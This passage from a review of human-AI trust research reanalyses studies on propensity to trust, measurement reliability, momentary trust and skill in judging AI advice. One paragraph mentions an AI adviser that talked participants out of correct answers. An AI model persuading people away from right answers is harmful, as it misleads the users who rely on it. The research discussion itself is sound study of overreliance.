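In these figures, a high propensity to trust looks more like leniency than incompetence. Trusting people switched to the AI's answer more often overall, and they were clearly more likely to abandon a right answer. Their higher RAIR is less certain, because its p-value of 0.039 is above the 0.017 threshold the researchers had set to account for testing several hypotheses. Their final decisions were about as accurate as other people's, as one would expect if some of the extra advice they took helped and the rest hurt.

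Participants who were more accurate on sub-facts also took more correct advice, but they didn't give up more of their own correct answers. This difference in RSR is the best evidence in the experiment that trust and skill are separate. He and colleagues don't report the correlation between propensity to trust and accuracy on sub-facts, which would test this more directly.

Propensity to trust was much more strongly related to what people said about the AI than to how they behaved. It accounted for about 48% of the variation in reported trust, while the display people were assigned accounted for about 1%. However, participants seem to have answered the propensity questions after the tasks, in the same questionnaire as the trust questions, so a good opinion of this AI may have led them to rate automation in general more favorably.

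People who said they knew more about language models trusted the AI more but didn't follow it more, and they performed slightly worse. He et al. suggest that expertise, familiarity with such systems and propensity to trust all raise trust beyond what the AI deserves and so lead to overreliance. Their results support this only for propensity to trust, since neither expertise nor familiarity correlated significantly with agreement, switching or RSR.

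The link between expertise and worse performance may also be a coincidence. The researchers tested 64 correlations between personal characteristics and other measures, so about one would pass their significance threshold by chance, and this one barely passed (p = 0.016).

A high expertise rating also does not mean that someone is competent, because participants rated their own familiarity with language models from 1 to 5 and nobody checked those ratings. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* distinguishes people's beliefs about their skill from their actual skill. It cites a review that found 16 questionnaires and tests of AI literacy, only three of which measured performance.

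### How few trials weaken a correlation

Propensity correlates at 0.73 with reported trust but only 0.17 with agreement. Part of the gap comes from measurement. Ten decisions give only a rough idea of how readily someone follows an AI, which limits how strongly agreement can correlate with anything else.

Psychologists describe this roughness with a measure's reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. The rest is chance. Reliability limits the correlation that a study can observe:

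- Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that people's true rates of keeping a right answer average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a study gives each person *n* chances to keep a right answer, the reliability of their score is *n* ÷ (*n* + 5). Suppose also that the true correlation with propensity is 0.50 in size and that the propensity questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80. The study would then observe the following, on average:

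| Trials per person | Reliability of the score | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.41 |

Many of the RSR scores in the fact-checking experiment rest on one or two decisions, so an observed correlation of −0.24 is about as strong as could be expected, even if the real link is much stronger.

From the published results, we estimate that the agreement score has a reliability of about 0.25, using a standard formula that compares how much people's totals vary with how much they would vary if the ten decisions were unrelated. If the questionnaire's reliability was 0.80, the observed correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.4.

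That estimate is uncertain, because correcting for unreliability also widens the margin of error, to about 0.3 either way. The same correction would raise the correlation with reported trust to about 0.9, so propensity would still predict reported trust much better than behaviour.

### Propensity measured before the tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, avoided the timing problem by asking about propensity to trust first. Their paper first reported the 30-task experiment that *The Belief Update Gate* reanalysed. They scripted the AI's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about images. Participants did the tasks in three blocks of ten, one block for each kind of task, in random order.

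At the start of each set, participants estimated how likely the AI was to get the next item right. Their estimates were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on the five-point propensity scale. The difference was still 7.3 points after the researchers controlled for self-rated AI literacy and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). People who rated their AI literacy higher also gave higher estimates.

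Only the first set of estimates came before any feedback, although Biswas and colleagues describe all of them that way. By the start of the second and third sets, people had already learned how the AI did on ten or twenty other items. The 8.4 points are an average over all three sets.

The effect of propensity to trust must have survived some feedback. If propensity had mattered only at the very beginning, each scale point would have had to shift trust by about 25 percentage points there to produce that average. The most and least trusting people would then have differed by the full range from 0% to 100%, which is hardly believable.

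Propensity to trust also predicted behaviour while people were getting feedback. Before each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. Each extra point of propensity raised the odds of choosing the AI by about a third, even among people who, at that point, thought the AI equally likely to be right. For someone otherwise undecided, that would raise the probability from 50% to 57%. The effect was only just statistically significant.

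Another result may reflect stable differences between people. Those who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one set of tasks tended to rate it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their experience over from one kind of task to another. But when they compared each person only with themselves, the link almost vanished, as it would if some people were simply more optimistic about AI throughout. This isn't conclusive, because each person contributed only two transitions between sets, and with so few, this method tends to underestimate any real carry-over.

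The experiment provides less evidence about competence. People chose whether to hand an item to the AI, not whether to accept a particular answer, so their choices can't show how well they told right answers from wrong ones. People who were more confident in their own ability handed over fewer items, whatever they thought of the AI's accuracy. Participants' opinions of the AI and of themselves therefore had separate effects, but confidence, like self-rated expertise, doesn't measure skill.

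### Momentary trust as an alternative

Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason argue in *Adjust for Trust* that reliance on an AI depends on how much someone trusts it at the time. They cite a 2022 review by René Riedl and a 2024 experiment by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues as finding that propensity to trust does not predict reliance.

Such findings don't necessarily conflict with those of He and colleagues. If the observed correlation is usually around 0.17, a study needs about 270 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, and many experiments on AI advice are smaller than that.

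Srinivasan and Thomason had 60 members of the public answer school science questions and 20 doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, answered again, learned which answer was right, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. For half of the public group, the AI's confidence scores were too high.

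The researchers took the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, grouped them by the person's trust rating after the previous problem, and worked out how people behaved at each level of trust. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations across the three sets of participants.

| Correlation of trust level with | Range |
|---|---|
| Switching to the AI's answer | 0.80 to 0.95 |
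| Accepting wrong advice | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Rejecting right advice | −0.90 to −0.74 |

When people trusted AI more, they accepted more of both its wrong and its right advice, as we would expect if trust reflects leniency. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was not low.

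These correlations can't be compared fairly with the much weaker ones for propensity, because they use averages at each of up to eleven levels of trust, and averaging removes most of the chance variation in individual decisions. If the probability of switching rose steadily from 20% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, the correlation would be 1 across the eleven averages but only about 0.32 across individual decisions.

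The results also don't separate momentary trust from disposition, because the researchers pooled everyone's decisions. The same correlations could appear even if nobody's trust ever changed, because trusting people would supply the high-trust decisions and wary people the low-trust ones. To isolate momentary trust, the researchers would have to compare the decisions each person made when their trust was above its usual level with those they made when it was below.

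There is some evidence that trust depended on more than the AI's latest results. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict people's trust ratings from their past interactions with the AI, including how often it had been right. Their best method's predictions correlated at 0.51 with the actual ratings, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. Lasting differences between people could explain part of the rest.

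The most useful evidence on competence comes from experiments that tried to change how people responded when their trust was high or low. In one, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. Their decisions improved, although the wait gave them no new information. This suggests that they could already judge the advice better than they had been, and had not tried because their trust was high.

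Another experiment used a real language model. People saw reasoning for a different answer when their trust was above 8, and reasoning for the model's answer when their trust was below 5. At high trust, people accepted wrong advice 42% of the time, down from 56%. At low trust, they rejected right advice 44% of the time, down from 65%. Across both cases, the gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice widened from about 17 percentage points to 32.

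Each group in these two experiments had only about 30 people, and what people were shown could have affected their trust. The people who counted as highly trusting may therefore have differed between the groups.

### People who enjoy effortful thinking

Trust in AI can depend on general dispositions as well as attitudes to AI. After the conversations in the first three experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants completed a general questionnaire on how easily others persuade them. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had a 3.9-point higher chance of adopting the adviser's answer.

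Most of this came from the questions on need for cognition. A person one standard deviation above average on these questions was 3.9 points less likely to adopt the adviser's answer. By comparison, when people got feedback in the third experiment, an adviser's good or bad record made a 46-point difference.

The 3.9-point figure combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show that people who enjoy thinking resist the AI because they see through its bad arguments. They may have resisted just as much when the adviser was right, which would make them harder to persuade but no better at telling good advice from bad. Participants also answered the questionnaire at the end, when some had just learned that the adviser had talked them out of right answers, and that may have affected how they described themselves.

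Within single experiments, the link between the questionnaire and persuasion was weak and inconsistent. Biswas and colleagues found no clear pattern for need for cognition either. People who scored higher on it started with slightly lower expectations of the AI, but the difference was not significant, and they were no less likely to let it answer for them.

### Measuring skill directly

Researchers need to measure competence by testing it, because experience with AI is a poor substitute for a test. On the science questions in *Adjust for Trust*, for example, people who regularly used AI to check facts accepted 30% of wrong advice, the same as people who had done so only occasionally, and they accepted less of the right advice (53% compared with 61%).

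Accuracy on sub-facts, which He and colleagues recorded, does test skill. But its correlation with team performance probably overstates how general that skill is, because both scores come from the same ten claims. Performance on one claim barely predicted performance on the others, so much of the correlation may come from this overlap rather than from a general ability. A separate set of claims, judged without AI, would give a better measure of general ability.

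According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 study by Riedl and Weidmann measured people's ability both with and without AI and found that ability with AI is a distinct trait. Someone who is good at a task alone may therefore not be as good at it with AI. However, this finding doesn't show that trust is a separate disposition, because ability with AI could include both a sensible level of leniency and a talent for spotting errors.

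Retesting the same people would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could measure each person's threshold and discrimination on one task, then again weeks later on a different one. If leniency is a disposition, each person's threshold should be similar both times, even among people with equal skill. Changing the task matters because scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks people happen to get, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out.

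Each person would also need to see many wrong outputs. Under the earlier assumptions, a reliability of 0.80 requires 20, but the fact-checkers saw three. Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiment comes closer to what is needed. Each participant saw about 43 wrong recommendations and had already sorted images alone, so researchers could use the data to test whether the people who accepted the most wrong advice were the least skilled or just the most lenient.
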